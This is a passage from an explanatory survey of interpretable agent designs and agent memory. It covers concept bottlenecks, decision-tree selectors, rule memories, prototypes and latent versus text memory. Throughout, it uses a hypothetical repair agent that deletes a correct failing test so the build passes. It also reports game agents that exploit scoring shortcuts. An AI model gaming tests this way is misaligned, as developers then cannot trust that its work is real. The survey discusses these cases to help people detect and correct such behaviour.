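The selector starts as a small neural network that learns from reward. An algorithm then copies its behaviour into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. In a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right when the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

The tree for Pong depended mostly on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and made little use of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then examined the opponent and found that the game moves its paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99, so the agent can closely estimate the ball's height from the paddle's. The paddle may even be more reliable than the ball itself, because the ball flickers on the screen.

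This habit does no harm in the normal game, and the score does not reveal it. To confirm the habit, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while the opponent kept playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep-learning agents fell to the level of random play. The usual tool for examining ordinary agents, a map of the parts of the screen that matter for a decision, had not exposed this weakness. It had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. The tree was more informative because it showed which relation between the objects the agent used.

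Delfosse and colleagues corrected this simply by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agents could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible paddle. They mostly won by hitting steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching.

They removed the whole object, which matters because a neural network could recompute a deleted relation such as "distance to the opponent" from the two objects' positions. This showed in another experiment, where they removed all the computed relations but kept the objects' basic properties. The decision trees got worse on six of nine games, but agents with a neural network as selector got noticeably worse on only one.

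Another game, Kangaroo, comes closer to the deleted test. The player is meant to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents stay there and punch. Here the agent understands the scoring perfectly well and the scoring is at fault. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward that depended on the distance between mother and child, and the agents then completed the level. In general, the developer can write an extra reward as a weighted sum of the readable relations,

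$$R^{\text{exp}}(\Gamma_t) = \sum_{g \in \Gamma_t} \alpha_g\, g,$$

where a positive $\alpha_g$ encourages the relation $g$ and a negative one discourages it. If the repair agent had a concept for the number of tests that its change removes, a developer could give that concept a negative weight, and deleting the invoice test would no longer pay.

The SCoBots scored at least about as well as the ordinary agents on all nine games, though each agent had only three training runs and developers helped the SCoBots by choosing which concepts to leave out. The SCoBots also had the advantage of an almost perfect list of objects, taken from the game's internal memory. When Delfosse and colleagues made the extractor miss 5% of objects and blurred the positions by about three pixels, the neural version did noticeably worse only in Kangaroo. The agents in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement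 Learning agents* (2024) instead find objects with networks trained without labels, and they choose actions with a set of rules.

Extracting objects is easier in one way for a software agent, because files, tests and test results are already separate, named items. Properties such as "agrees with the specification" would be the difficult part, because no function can read them directly from the screen or the file system.

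### Rules that developers can check before release

By overwriting a score, a developer learns how the model would treat one input. To know what it would do with any input, the developer needs to understand $f$ as a whole, which is hardly possible if $f$ is a neural network. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) replace $f$ with a memory of written rules. Their Concept-based Memory Reasoner learns the rules from examples, and developers can inspect the complete list before anyone uses the model.

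Each rule gives every concept one of three roles. The concept must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant. For a new input, one network predicts the concepts and another selects a rule from the memory. The model then evaluates the rule by plain logic, without any neural network. In probabilities, with $r$ for the rule and $y$ for the decision, this reads

$$p(y, r, c \mid x) = p(y \mid c, r)\; p(r \mid x)\; p(c \mid x).$$

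For instance, the system learned from restaurant reviews to call a review negative if it describes none of the food, ambience and noise level as good.

Suppose the repair agent has learned three rules for deleting a test:

1. The test covers a dropped feature and does not agree with the specification.
2. Its result varies between identical runs and it does not agree with the specification.
3. Its result varies between identical runs.

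The developer wants to ensure that the agent never deletes a test that agrees with the specification. A program can combine the rules into a single logical formula, leaving the choice of rule open, and check whether this requirement follows. The requirement doesn't follow, because rule 3 permits deleting an unreliable test whatever the specification contains. If the developer changes the role of "agrees with the specification" in rule 3 from irrelevant to absent, the check succeeds for every possible input and every choice of rule. Debot and colleagues ran this kind of check on a model that labels photographs of faces. They confirmed that it would never call a bald person's hair wavy, because every rule that could lead to "wavy hair" required that the person not be bald.

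Such a proof covers only the step from concepts to decision. In the invoice episode, the agent gave "agrees with the specification" a score of 0.2 although the test was right. An agent with verified rules could make the same misjudgement and delete the test, and the proof would still be valid. A learning agent would also need a new check each time its rules changed.

Developers can add their own rules while the system is learning. Debot and colleagues tested this on a task in which the model adds two handwritten digits. They made the memory too small to hold all the correct rules, and the system learned some wrong ones. When they added correct rules halfway through training, the system in every run began to use them and also corrected the rules it had learned itself. All of these experiments were on classification, so the method may not work as well for an agent that acts over many steps.

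The selector is the weak point for readability. It receives the original input, so its choice of rule can depend on things that no concept covers. Debot and colleagues prove that with three suitable rules the selector could produce any decision, whatever the concepts. One rule would always give "yes", another would require every concept to be present, and the third would require every concept to be absent. To produce a "no", the selector would only have to pick a rule that the current concepts fail. The written rules would then be true but useless, because the selector would determine the decision. To discourage this, the training also rewards rules that resemble the positive examples for which the selector picks them. A rule that always gives "yes" resembles nothing in particular, so it gets little of this reward.

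### Concepts from a teacher's examples

All the systems so far start with a fixed list of concepts. *Analogical Concept Memory for Architectures Implementing the Common Model of Cognition* (Mohan and Klenk, 2022) describes an agent, AILEEN, that learns new concepts from a teacher, a few examples at a time. AILEEN works at a simulated table with simple coloured objects. It runs on Soar, a cognitive architecture (a general design for agents with separate memories for facts, events and skills).

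When the teacher mentions a "red cylinder" and AILEEN doesn't know the word "red", it creates a new symbol for the concept and stores the object in front of it as the first example. The example is a list of facts about the object, such as its colour and shape. When the next example is a red cube, the system lines up the two lists and counts how many examples contain each fact. Both objects have the same colour, so that fact gets a probability of 1. "Cylinder" and "cube" each occur in one of the two examples and get 0.5. Only facts above 0.6 count as part of the concept, so it includes the colour but neither shape.

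A developer can read the result as a table, and can see from it what the agent has misunderstood. Suppose somebody teaches the repair agent the concept "unreliable test" in this way with three examples:

| Fact | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result varies between identical runs | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| Belongs to the billing module | yes | yes | no | 0.67 |
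| Calls an outside service | no | yes | no | 0.33 |

The same threshold also makes belonging to the billing module part of the concept of unreliability, which would count against the invoice test for no good reason. Adding one more example from another module fixes this by lowering the figure to 0.5. A neural network could easily learn the same false association, but developers would have no such table to inspect.

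AILEEN learns actions from demonstrations, recording each as a situation, an act and an outcome. In one record, the cone starts on one side of the cylinder, the agent then holds the cone, and the cone ends up on the other side. The agent generalises over several such records to form a concept of the action, just as it generalises over examples of red objects. To carry out an instruction, it matches the current scene to the concept, infers which state should come next and plans a sequence of simple movements, such as picking up and placing, to reach it.

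These records have the same parts as the cases in a case base, but the agent uses the outcome as a goal. This could help with the deleted test. If every demonstration of "repair the build" ended with all the tests still in place, and the records included that fact, the fact would have a probability of 1 and be part of the goal. A plan that deleted a test would then not reach the goal, even if the build passed.

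After 15 lessons, AILEEN recognised every colour and shape in a test of five questions and did not mistake one for another. It also learned positions such as "left of" from few examples, although some objects rolled out of place during the tests, which lowered its score. It stored a new example only when it failed to understand the teacher, which kept its memory small.

Mohan and Klenk assume that the teacher, who supplies both the words and the examples, is well-meaning and correct, and the agent has no defence against one who isn't. The agent can also learn only concepts it can express using the four shapes and five colours that its vision system reports. The vision system assigns every object the nearest of those colours, so an orange ball would reach the concept memory as red or yellow, and no number of examples could teach the agent the word "orange".

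### Decisions by likeness to chosen situations

People often explain a judgement by pointing to a similar case. A model can also decide by comparing a new input with stored examples, called prototypes, and it needs no named concepts to do so. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) traces the idea to an image classifier that Li and colleagues published in 2017. The classifier learned its prototypes as points in the network's internal space and classified an image by its distance from them. These points were lists of numbers, so the system also needed a decoder, a second network that turned each prototype into a picture.

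Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, applied prototypes to agents that learn by reward, and let people choose them. Their prototype-wrapper network, or PW-Net, goes around an agent that has already learned its task. Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023), in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out how it works. The wrapper keeps all of the original agent except its last layer, and so obtains the activations $z$ that the agent computes for the current situation. For each action $i$ and each prototype $j$ of that action, a small trainable layer converts $z$ into a new vector $z_{i,j}$. The wrapper compares this with the prototype $p_{i,j}$:

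$$\text{sim}(z_{i,j}, p_{i,j}) = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad d = \lVert z_{i,j} - p_{i,j} \rVert.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is small and prevents a division by zero. The similarity is high when the distance $d$ is close to zero and falls towards zero as it grows. The strength of each action is then a weighted sum of similarities,

$$a'_i = \sum_j W'_{i,j}\, \text{sim}(z_{i,j}, p_{i,j}).$$

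People choose the prototypes and set the weights $W'$. In a driving game, they pick a scene that calls for a left turn, another for braking, and so on. Only the small conversion layers learn to reproduce the original agent's actions.

For the repair agent, a developer might choose one past episode as the prototype for "repair the code" and an episode in which the team had dropped a feature as the prototype for "remove the test". Suppose a new failure has a squared distance of 0.09 from the first prototype and 1 from the second. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and both weights equal to 1, the similarities are $\log(1.09/0.10) \approx 2.39$ and $\log(2/1.01) \approx 0.68$. The agent repairs the code, and the developer can see which episode it treated as most similar.

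In the driving game, Borzillo and colleagues measured an average reward of 218.6 with the wrapper and 218.4 for the original agent. In Pong, the wrapper averaged 10.7 and the original agent 11.9, and the two chose the same move about 89% of the time. Because their moves sometimes differ, the prototypes explain what the wrapped agent does but aren't a reliable explanation of the original.

Training also teaches the conversion layers to imitate the original agent's mistakes. If the original agent deletes correct tests, training will tend to place those situations close to the prototype for "remove the test", however carefully the developer chose that prototype. The developer would then see a reasonable example next to an unreasonable decision, and would have to notice that the two situations aren't really alike.

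Choosing prototypes by hand takes time and knowledge of the task, so both Borzillo and colleagues and Vamshi and Yang automate it. Borzillo and colleagues let the network learn a pool of prototypes that several actions can share. At intervals during training, they replace each learned prototype with the nearest real situation from the agent's experience, which people can look at. Their version earned a reward of 219.4 in the driving game and 13.0 in Pong. Simpler ways of learning the prototypes did much worse, earning about 112 in the driving game.

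Vamshi and Yang choose the prototypes before training the wrapper. A small network first arranges the agent's recorded situations so that those with the same action lie close together. It learns one central point for each action, and the recorded situation nearest to that point becomes the prototype. The wrapper then trains with these prototypes fixed. Its rewards were about as high as the original agents' in six tasks. In one of these, a simulated humanoid with 17 controls learns to stand up, and Vamshi and Yang consider it impractical to choose examples for this task by hand.

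It isn't clear how much a person learns from the prototypes in that task. Each situation is a long list of joint positions and speeds, not a picture. An automatic method can find a typical list, but a person still has to interpret it. Vamshi and Yang also group situations by the strongest control, ignoring its direction, so a prototype for a joint doesn't distinguish bending from stretching. They used the driving game to test prototypes with people because people can easily understand a picture of a road.

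### Concepts that nobody has named

All of these designs depend on something people supply. Koh and colleagues' method needs labels, Delfosse and colleagues' method needs an object extractor and a set of functions, AILEEN needs a teacher, and the original PW-Net needs hand-picked situations and weights. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner learns its own rules, but only from data with concept labels. Sooner or later the agent will need a distinction that people didn't supply.

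A strict bottleneck can't use information outside its named concepts, and usually loses some accuracy as a result. In a task that involved adding two digits, Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1. The accuracy of a bottleneck with a neural decision network fell from 97.4% to 72.5%. Their own system fell only from 97.3% to 94.7%, because its selector still sees the original images, but no rule shows what the selector has learned about the missing digits. Other designers add an explicit side channel. Delfosse and colleagues mention an agent by Zabounidis and colleagues that can pass extra, unnamed information to its action selector. They left such a channel out of their own agents to keep them understandable, so those agents have no concept of a maze, which Ms. Pac-Man requires, until a developer writes one.

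Prototypes are more flexible than named concepts because an example can stand for something that has no name. A developer could choose an episode in which a test failed for a hard-to-describe reason, and the agent could recognise similar ones. But an example has many features, and it doesn't show which of them matter. The invoice episode could serve as an example of a rounding error, a failure in the billing module or a test that survived two edits.

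Leaving a concept out can also be useful. The agents in Pong improved once they could no longer see the opponent. The repair agent may have learned to delete a test that still fails after two edits, without ever naming that concept. If its bottleneck has no score for the number of failed edits, it can't delete a test for that reason, unless training has encoded the same information in another score, such as the one for tests whose results vary.

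## Storing experience as numbers: the case for performance and compactness

A language model computes with vectors, so it has to convert a note into numbers before using it. When the agent writes a new note, the model converts numbers back into words. Some researchers think an agent should skip both conversions and store the numbers. This can reduce computation, leave more of the model's attention for the current task, and preserve details that are hard to describe, such as the layout of a web page.

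Developers can't directly read experience stored as numbers, known as latent memory, and its advocates mostly concede this. Whether it performs better than text depends on the task. Agents that operate websites from screenshots have succeeded more often with a well-trained latent memory than with written lessons, while models that answer questions about written facts have done better with the original text. Latent memory also tends to take more disk space than text, often far more, although its advocates call it compact. Readable designs have drawbacks too, but several recent ones lose little or no accuracy.

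### Why vectors might work better than words

*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that language is a wasteful medium for a machine. Most tokens in a written chain of reasoning keep the text grammatical and coherent but carry little of its content. Each token takes a full pass through the network, and choosing it from a fixed vocabulary can discard information that no word captures. For instance, the repair agent's note "deleted the failing test" leaves out most of what the model had computed about the code at that moment, perhaps including how strongly the evidence suggested that the test was wrong. A saved vector might keep some of this information.

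*FlashMem* (2026) applies the argument to agent memory. Text is transparent, but it packs little information into each token, so a few retrieved notes can use up much of the model's limited attention. The burden also grows over a long task because, as *Toward Efficient Agents* points out, each step's output becomes part of the next step's input.

Hu and colleagues write that latent memory "prioritizes performance and scalability over interpretability". They recommend it for agents that combine text with images and for small devices. They also see its poor readability as an advantage for privacy, since nobody can simply open the store and read a customer's details. They recommend text where people need to trace a decision back to its source, as in legal and compliance work. By that standard, the repair agent's record of deleted tests should be text.

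### How systems make latent memory

A system can generate latent memory, reuse numbers the model has already computed, or compress existing numbers. *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes these three methods from the survey by Hu and colleagues.

A trained component generates latent memory by reading the agent's experience and producing vectors that the model can take as input. Some systems do this in advance, but MemGen does it while the model is writing its answer.

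Reuse usually involves the key-value (KV) cache. For each token it reads, a transformer computes a key and a value in every layer. It compares later tokens with the keys to determine which earlier tokens matter, then takes information from the corresponding values. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) explains that without a cache the model would have to recompute the keys and values of all previous tokens at every step. The cache normally disappears when the task ends, but a memory system can save it and load it again later.

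Compression makes a saved cache smaller by dropping or merging entries. One method ranks the entries by importance and decides how many to keep in each layer under an overall limit. Hu and colleagues warn that a compressed cache can be harder to interpret or verify than one reused unchanged, and that compression takes additional computing. Systems can also combine the methods. FlashMem, for example, generates its memory from keys and values the model has already computed, and activates it according to how uncertain the model is.

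### What "compact" means

A memory can be compact because it takes few bytes to store, because it gives the model few positions to attend to, or because it needs little computation before the model can use it. A system may do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Consider a note of 1,000 tokens. At about four bytes a token, it takes 4 kilobytes as text. Now suppose the model has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, and that every key and value in a head consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes each. The cache for a single token then takes

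$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes},$$

where the first 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value. The whole note takes about 131 megabytes, or roughly 33,000 times as much as the text. If a compressor instead turns the note into 8 vectors of 4,096 numbers, these take 8 × 4,096 × 2 = 65,536 bytes, or about 66 kilobytes.

| Form of the note | Storage | Positions to attend to | Computing before use |
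|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 kilobytes | 1,000 | Process 1,000 tokens |
| KV cache | 131 megabytes | 1,000 | Load the cache and correct it for the new context |
| 8 vectors | 66 kilobytes | 8 | Process 8 vectors |

The text is by far the smallest on disk, but the model has to process it again for each new task. The eight vectors enter the model as if they were eight tokens, so attending to them takes the least computation, though they may not preserve the whole note. The KV cache keeps the detail and saves most of the processing, but the model still has to attend to 1,000 positions.

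Ten thousand such notes would take 40 megabytes as text and 1.3 terabytes as KV caches. A graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold about 610 of the cached notes, with no room left for the model. *KEEP* (2026) proposes a memory system for robots and similar agents that deals with this by storing the caches in the computer's ordinary memory and loading only the relevant ones. The system loads the cache for some layers while the processor works on others, which hides part of the loading delay.

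### Correcting a saved cache

A saved KV cache also goes stale, because a note's keys and values depend on the text before it, and that text is different when the agent retrieves the note for another task. For example, the repair agent may have first processed the invoice note after a message about billing, and later need it after a message about shipping. The model would then compute different keys and values for the same words.

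Pandey, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKVShift*, studied the difference between the stale and the fresh numbers. They found that much of it is an offset that all the tokens of a note have in common. Their method recomputes a small share of the tokens, averages the change in these to estimate the offset $\hat\mu$, and applies it to the rest:

$$K_j^{\text{corrected}} = K_j^{\text{saved}} + w_j\,\hat\mu.$$

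$K_j$ is the key of token $j$, and the weight $w_j$, between 0 and 1, is larger for tokens whose numbers changed more in the first layer. The method adjusts values in the same way. For example, if it recomputes 100 of a note's 1,000 tokens and a certain number in their keys rises by 0.30 on average, it adds 0.30 to that number for a remaining token of weight 1, and 0.15 for one of weight 0.5.

The correction makes a large difference. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, one small model had an F1 score of 0.339 when it fully reprocessed the retrieved notes. With only 10% of the tokens refreshed, it scored 0.319 using AgentKVShift and 0.178 using an earlier method that left the rest stale. Across three models and two memory systems, AgentKVShift stayed within 8% of the score for full reprocessing. It processed the input 2 to 3.5 times faster than without reuse.

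These results weaken the case for giving up text to gain speed. The notes Pandey and colleagues used still exist as text, and the cache is only a second copy that the model can load faster. A developer can therefore read and correct the notes, as long as the system then deletes the old cache.

### NextMem: written facts as 15 vectors

Reducing the number of positions requires compression. *NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a passage of text into 15 vectors and can turn them back into text. The same language model does both, with a small set of additional parameters for encoding and another for decoding.

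The encoder makes the vectors one at a time. It reads the text $s$, followed by a special marker, and takes the activations of the last layer at the final position as the first vector, $h^1$. It adds this vector to its input and computes the next one, so that

$$h^{i+1} = f_{\text{enc}}(s, h^1, \ldots, h^i),$$

and it stops after 15. The decoder receives only the vectors and writes out the text.

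Training has two stages. The model first learns to repeat a text word for word. The decoder then stays fixed while the encoder learns to replace more and more of the text with vectors. It first replaces the opening block with one vector, then the first two blocks with two vectors, and so on. The decoder has to restore the missing words, so the encoder must learn to store them in the vectors. Without this second stage, reconstruction failed almost completely.

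Reconstruction is good but not exact. The F1 score for overlap between the original and restored words was 0.98 on passages from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 0.86 on passages from English exams. Even 0.98 may be too low for a case record. If the decoder's only error in the invoice case were to write 412 passing tests instead of 411, the score would hardly change, although the test that did not pass is the most important fact in the record.

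Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could answer questions from the memory. It answered from the vectors directly, from the text the decoder had restored, or from the original text:

| Questions | Vectors | Restored text | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 93.5% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 32.2% | 75.7% | 93.4% |
| LoCoMo (conversations) | 28.7% | 54.1% | 69.9% |
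| LongMemEval (conversations) | 19.7% | 54.0% | 69.7% |

The vectors reduce attention computation only when the model uses them directly, and accuracy then falls by 40 to 60 percentage points. Decoding them back into text first recovers much of that accuracy, but it takes more work than reading stored text because the decoder has to generate every token before the model reads them all. In every test, the model was more accurate with the original text.

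Text takes less space than the vectors NextMem uses to store it. NextMem works on passages of about 128 tokens, or half a kilobyte of text, and encodes each as fifteen vectors of 4,096 numbers, which take about 123 kilobytes. A version that rounds each number to one of 16 levels reconstructs the text nearly as well and needs about 35 kilobytes, still around 70 times the size of the original.

A competing system, ICAE, did better when the model used its vectors directly, scoring 85.7% on HotpotQA. However, the version in this comparison makes 128 vectors, about as many as a passage has tokens, so the model has roughly as many positions to attend to as it would with the text.

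NextMem's vectors can also serve as a search index, so the system doesn't need a separate one. On HotpotQA, searching with them returned a relevant passage in the first five results for 72% of questions, compared with 96% for BGE, a model that produces vectors only for search.

The vectors are less opaque than they look because their order roughly follows that of the text. When Zhang and colleagues changed a name in one sentence of a passage, the vectors changed mainly at the corresponding place in the sequence. The researchers suggest that this order could allow precise edits. For example, a developer might replace the vectors for "test is unreliable" and leave the rest of the note alone. The experiment didn't test such edits, only how the vectors respond to a changed text.

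The decoder's accuracy also weakens Hu and colleagues' point about privacy. Anyone who has both the vectors and the decoder can recover nearly the whole text, including the details of a customer's invoice. Unreadable storage protects against a casual reader, but companies would still need to encrypt the vectors.

### FocusMem: past screenshots as 8 vectors

Latent memory has done much better with experience that is hard to write down. *FocusMem*, by a different team (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), introduces a memory for agents that use websites by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. A written lesson can easily leave out where a button was or how a page responded, but inserting all the old screenshots would make the model's input very long.

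FocusMem finds the three most similar past episodes and turns each into eight vectors. It does the same with earlier parts of the current task, in chunks of four events, so the model receives at most 48 vectors of memory. The language model stays frozen, and only the parts that make and select the vectors learn.

Zhang and colleagues started from a simple compressor that learns only from whether its vectors help the model choose the right next action. They made three additions, the first of which trains the vectors to preserve more of the content. The model answers questions about an episode twice, once from the full record and once from the vectors, and training brings the two sets of answers closer together. Questions about past episodes cover reusable procedures, and questions about the current task cover progress so far.

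Another addition adapts the vectors to the current step. An online shopping episode may include searching, filtering and checking a price, and an agent about to filter needs different details from one checking a price. The system therefore makes eight new vectors from the same episode at each step. The last addition is a gate that can exclude an episode that seems irrelevant.

On 200 shopping tasks, the agent's success rate was 41.0% without memory and 45.5% with the simple compressor. It rose to 50.5% with the training on content, 54.5% with vectors that adapt to the step, and 59.0% with the gate. The average results on five sets of web tasks were as follows:

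| Memory | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Written lessons (ReasoningBank) | 31.7% |
| Full past episodes, with screenshots | 33.2% |
| Simple compressor | 33.7% |
| Mem-W, an earlier latent memory | 42.5% |
| FocusMem | 48.3% |

This is the strongest result for latent storage among the systems described here, but it doesn't show that vectors are better than words in general. FocusMem learned from 23,438 recorded episodes how to compress experience, while ReasoningBank relies on a language model to write its lessons. The simple compressor, trained on the same episodes as FocusMem, beat the written lessons by only two points, so most of FocusMem's advantage seems to come from what it learns to preserve and when it uses that information. Developers could perhaps get some of this benefit by training a system to write better notes. Another AI model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, judged whether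 each task had succeeded, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may have introduced some bias.

The memory also slowed the agent, from 7.7 to 13.1 seconds per step. Because the agent needed fewer steps, the time for a whole task rose proportionally less, from 73 to 110 seconds. Most of the delay came from making new vectors at each step. Making them requires going back to a fuller encoding of the episode, so the system has to store more than the eight vectors.

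Storing episodes as vectors also loses some detail. Zhang and colleagues asked the model general questions about past episodes, which it had to answer using only the vectors. On a scale from 0 to 100, its answers scored 54.2 after training on actions alone and 74.6 after the training on content.

A developer can still inspect part of FocusMem, because the system stores the original episode behind each set of vectors. If the repair agent used such a memory, a developer could see that it had retrieved the invoice episode, then read the record and remove it. The developer would find it much harder to tell what information the eight vectors held, for example whether they included the deletion in that episode or only the passing build.

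The developer could also see whether the gate had let the episode through. In one test, Zhang and colleagues replaced all three retrieved episodes with irrelevant ones. The share of episodes that passed the gate fell from 86% to 35%, and the agent's success rate was 9 to 11 points higher than without the gate. These episodes came from unrelated tasks and were easy to recognise as irrelevant. The invoice episode would be harder to recognise because it resembles the failing shipping test and is misleading only because of what the agent did.

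### What readable concepts cost

The drawbacks of readable concepts are easier to measure, because researchers can compare a concept bottleneck with an ordinary network on the same task. A bottleneck loses a lot of accuracy if it lacks a concept that the task needs, as when Debot and colleagues removed two digits from an addition task. Using thousands of concepts avoids this, but that is too many for anyone to check.

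Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, looked for the smallest set of concepts that still gives good results. They begin with a large pool of features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active for a given input. An ordinary classifier without a bottleneck acts as a teacher. The system then adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that best explains where the bottleneck still differs from the teacher. The score of feature $j$ is

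$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^\top R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert},$$

where $c_j$ lists how active the feature is on each training example and $R$ lists the remaining differences.

Suppose a bottleneck for the repair agent has to match a teacher's scores for deleting a test. On four failed builds, the bottleneck's scores are too low by 2, 0, 2 and 0. A feature with activity 1 on the first and third builds, and 0 on the others, gets a selection score of (2 + 2)/√2 ≈ 2.8. A feature with activity 1 on all four builds gets (2 + 2)/√4 = 2. The system adds the first feature, which is active only where the bottleneck is wrong. To save time, it computes selection scores only for features that respond to parts of the input that the teacher uses but the bottleneck does not yet use.

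On a set of news articles, a bottleneck with an average of 94 concepts assigned 90.4% of the articles to the right topic, the same share as a simple classifier that used 31,477 features from the same pool. At one minute per concept, a developer would need about an hour and a half to check the smaller set and about 525 hours to check the larger one. On sentences from medical abstracts, 100 concepts gave 76.0% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for 25,893 features.

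Across six sets of images, the bottlenecks used an average of 145 concepts and were on average 0.4 percentage points less accurate than their teachers. Telling apart seven kinds of skin lesion took the most concepts. The bottleneck needed 135 to reach 90% of its own final accuracy, and more than twice as many to reach 98%. An older method was more accurate on this task but used about ten times as many concepts.

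Stammer and colleagues also reduced the number of concepts a developer must read for a single decision. During training, they repeatedly switched off all concepts after a random point in the list, so the classifier learned to work with only the first few. It can stop adding concepts as soon as it is confident enough. It needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence on one photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

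So a readable bottleneck can lose almost no accuracy, at least in classification. Its decisions may still be unsound, because the bottleneck, like PW-Net, learns its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher tends to delete any test that survives two edits, the system will search for a feature that captures this. A developer has a reasonable chance of finding that feature, though, because there are only 94 concepts to check. The features also start without names. An automated system can propose names, but Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check them.

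Making a whole network readable has greater drawbacks. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They could then isolate the parts responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a string in program code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Setting more weights to zero made the models less capable, but larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and readability. The researchers had difficulty keeping the networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than in the models that run today's agents.

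### When a case base grows too large

Another drawback of readable cases is that the agent has more of them to search through as it learns. Each new case may help with a future problem, but the extra search time can outweigh the benefit of the additional cases, which researchers in case-based reasoning call "swamping."

Suppose the repair agent takes a thousandth of a second to compare a new failure with one stored case. With 1,000 cases, the search takes 1 second and the repair takes 60 seconds on average. With 10,000 cases, the search takes 10 seconds and the repair takes 55, because the agent finds slightly better matches, so the total rises from 61 to 65 seconds. Modern search indexes delay this effect by not comparing every case. But a larger store also contains more cases that only look relevant, and reading them takes attention.

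Stocker (2026) notes in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* that Memento keeps every case it receives, without a quality filter, and that its designers recognise swamping as a problem. Deleting the cases that the agent uses least would reduce swamping, but it can remove the only case that solves a rare problem. Stocker credits Smyth and Keane (1995) with deletion strategies that consider the case base's competence, meaning the range of problems it can solve.

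A small example shows the difference:

| Case | Failures it helps to repair | Times retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a rounding rule | Wrong amounts in billing, shipping and tax | 40 |
| Corrected a rounding constant | Wrong amounts in billing and shipping | 35 |
| Renewed a certificate | Expired certificates | 1 |

If the agent had to remove one case and chose the least used, it would lose the certificate case and no longer have a case for repairing that kind of failure. A strategy that preserves competence would delete the case about the rounding constant, because the case about the rounding rule covers the same failures. In practice, a system has to estimate what each case covers, for example by testing which of its stored problems the case would solve.

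This estimate depends on what the agent counts as a solution. If every passing build counts, deleting the failing test "solves" billing failures, shipping failures and almost anything else a test reveals. The invoice case would then seem to have the widest coverage in the store, and the system might delete the real repairs as redundant. A developer could notice this in a readable table of coverage, whereas in a store of vectors the only sign might be a growing number of missing tests.

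Filtering cases before they enter the store is another way to limit swamping. Stocker added a case base to an agent that builds prediction models for data-science competitions. Each case holds a problem description, a solution summary, the complete code and measures of its quality. A new case has to pass five quality checks, and the system looks for near-duplicates among existing cases.

Stocker tested the agent with and without the case base in two competitions. With cases, the agent averaged 81.5% accuracy in one competition, compared with 81.0% without, and its results varied less between runs. In the other, the agent without cases explored more widely and improved its best solution by more. Each setting had only four runs, and the agent used cases only in the competition where it had collected them. Still, using readable cases caused no clear loss of accuracy in these tests.

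### Searching by vectors and answering from text

A system doesn't have to use the same form of memory for finding information and for acting on it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose LatentGraphMem, which uses vectors to search and text to answer. It reads a long document in sections and extracts facts made up of two things and the relation between them, such as "agent, deleted, invoice test". It keeps at most 150 of these facts and computes a vector $u_i$ for each one. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector $v$ and scores each fact by

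$$s_i = v^\top W u_i,$$

where $W$ is a table of learned weights. It then writes out the 30 facts with the highest scores, and a separate language model answers from these and the question alone.

A developer can therefore read everything the answer was based on. If the repair agent used this design and decided to delete a test, the developer could check whether the earlier deletion was among the 30 selected facts. As with Memento's learned retrieval, the developer could not tell from the scores why the system had chosen it, but could look through all 150 facts to see whether the system had left out something important.

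Zhang and colleagues compared the hybrid with other memories on three sets of questions. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it answered 63.3% correctly on average. MemGen, which stores only vectors, reached 54.6%, and the best of four memories with readable structures reached 43.3%. All four scored below a model that read the full text with no separate memory, which reached 54.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in extracting and retrieving facts from long, noisy text. The hybrid also did worse when they searched its graph without vectors.

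The hybrid did less well on another measure, ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches the correct answer. It scored 49.7, while the model that read the full text scored 52.6. The test documents were also fairly short, averaging about 1,400 tokens, so the full text easily fitted into the prompt. An agent with months of experience couldn't fit all of it into a prompt.

On documents of 6,000 to 10,000 tokens, the hybrid took 12 to 14 seconds per question. MemGen took 9 to 16 seconds, and A-Mem, one of the readable memories, took 17 to 45. The hybrid therefore kept most of the speed of latent storage, even though the model answered from text.

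Hybrids don't always do best, however. In the web tasks, Zhang and colleagues also tested a memory modelled on HyMEM, which combines both forms. The agent succeeded 37.8% of the time with this hybrid, compared with 31.7% with written lessons and 48.3% with FocusMem. For tasks that depend on what a page looked like, developers who insist on readable memory may currently have to accept a lower success rate.

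## Translating stored activations into words

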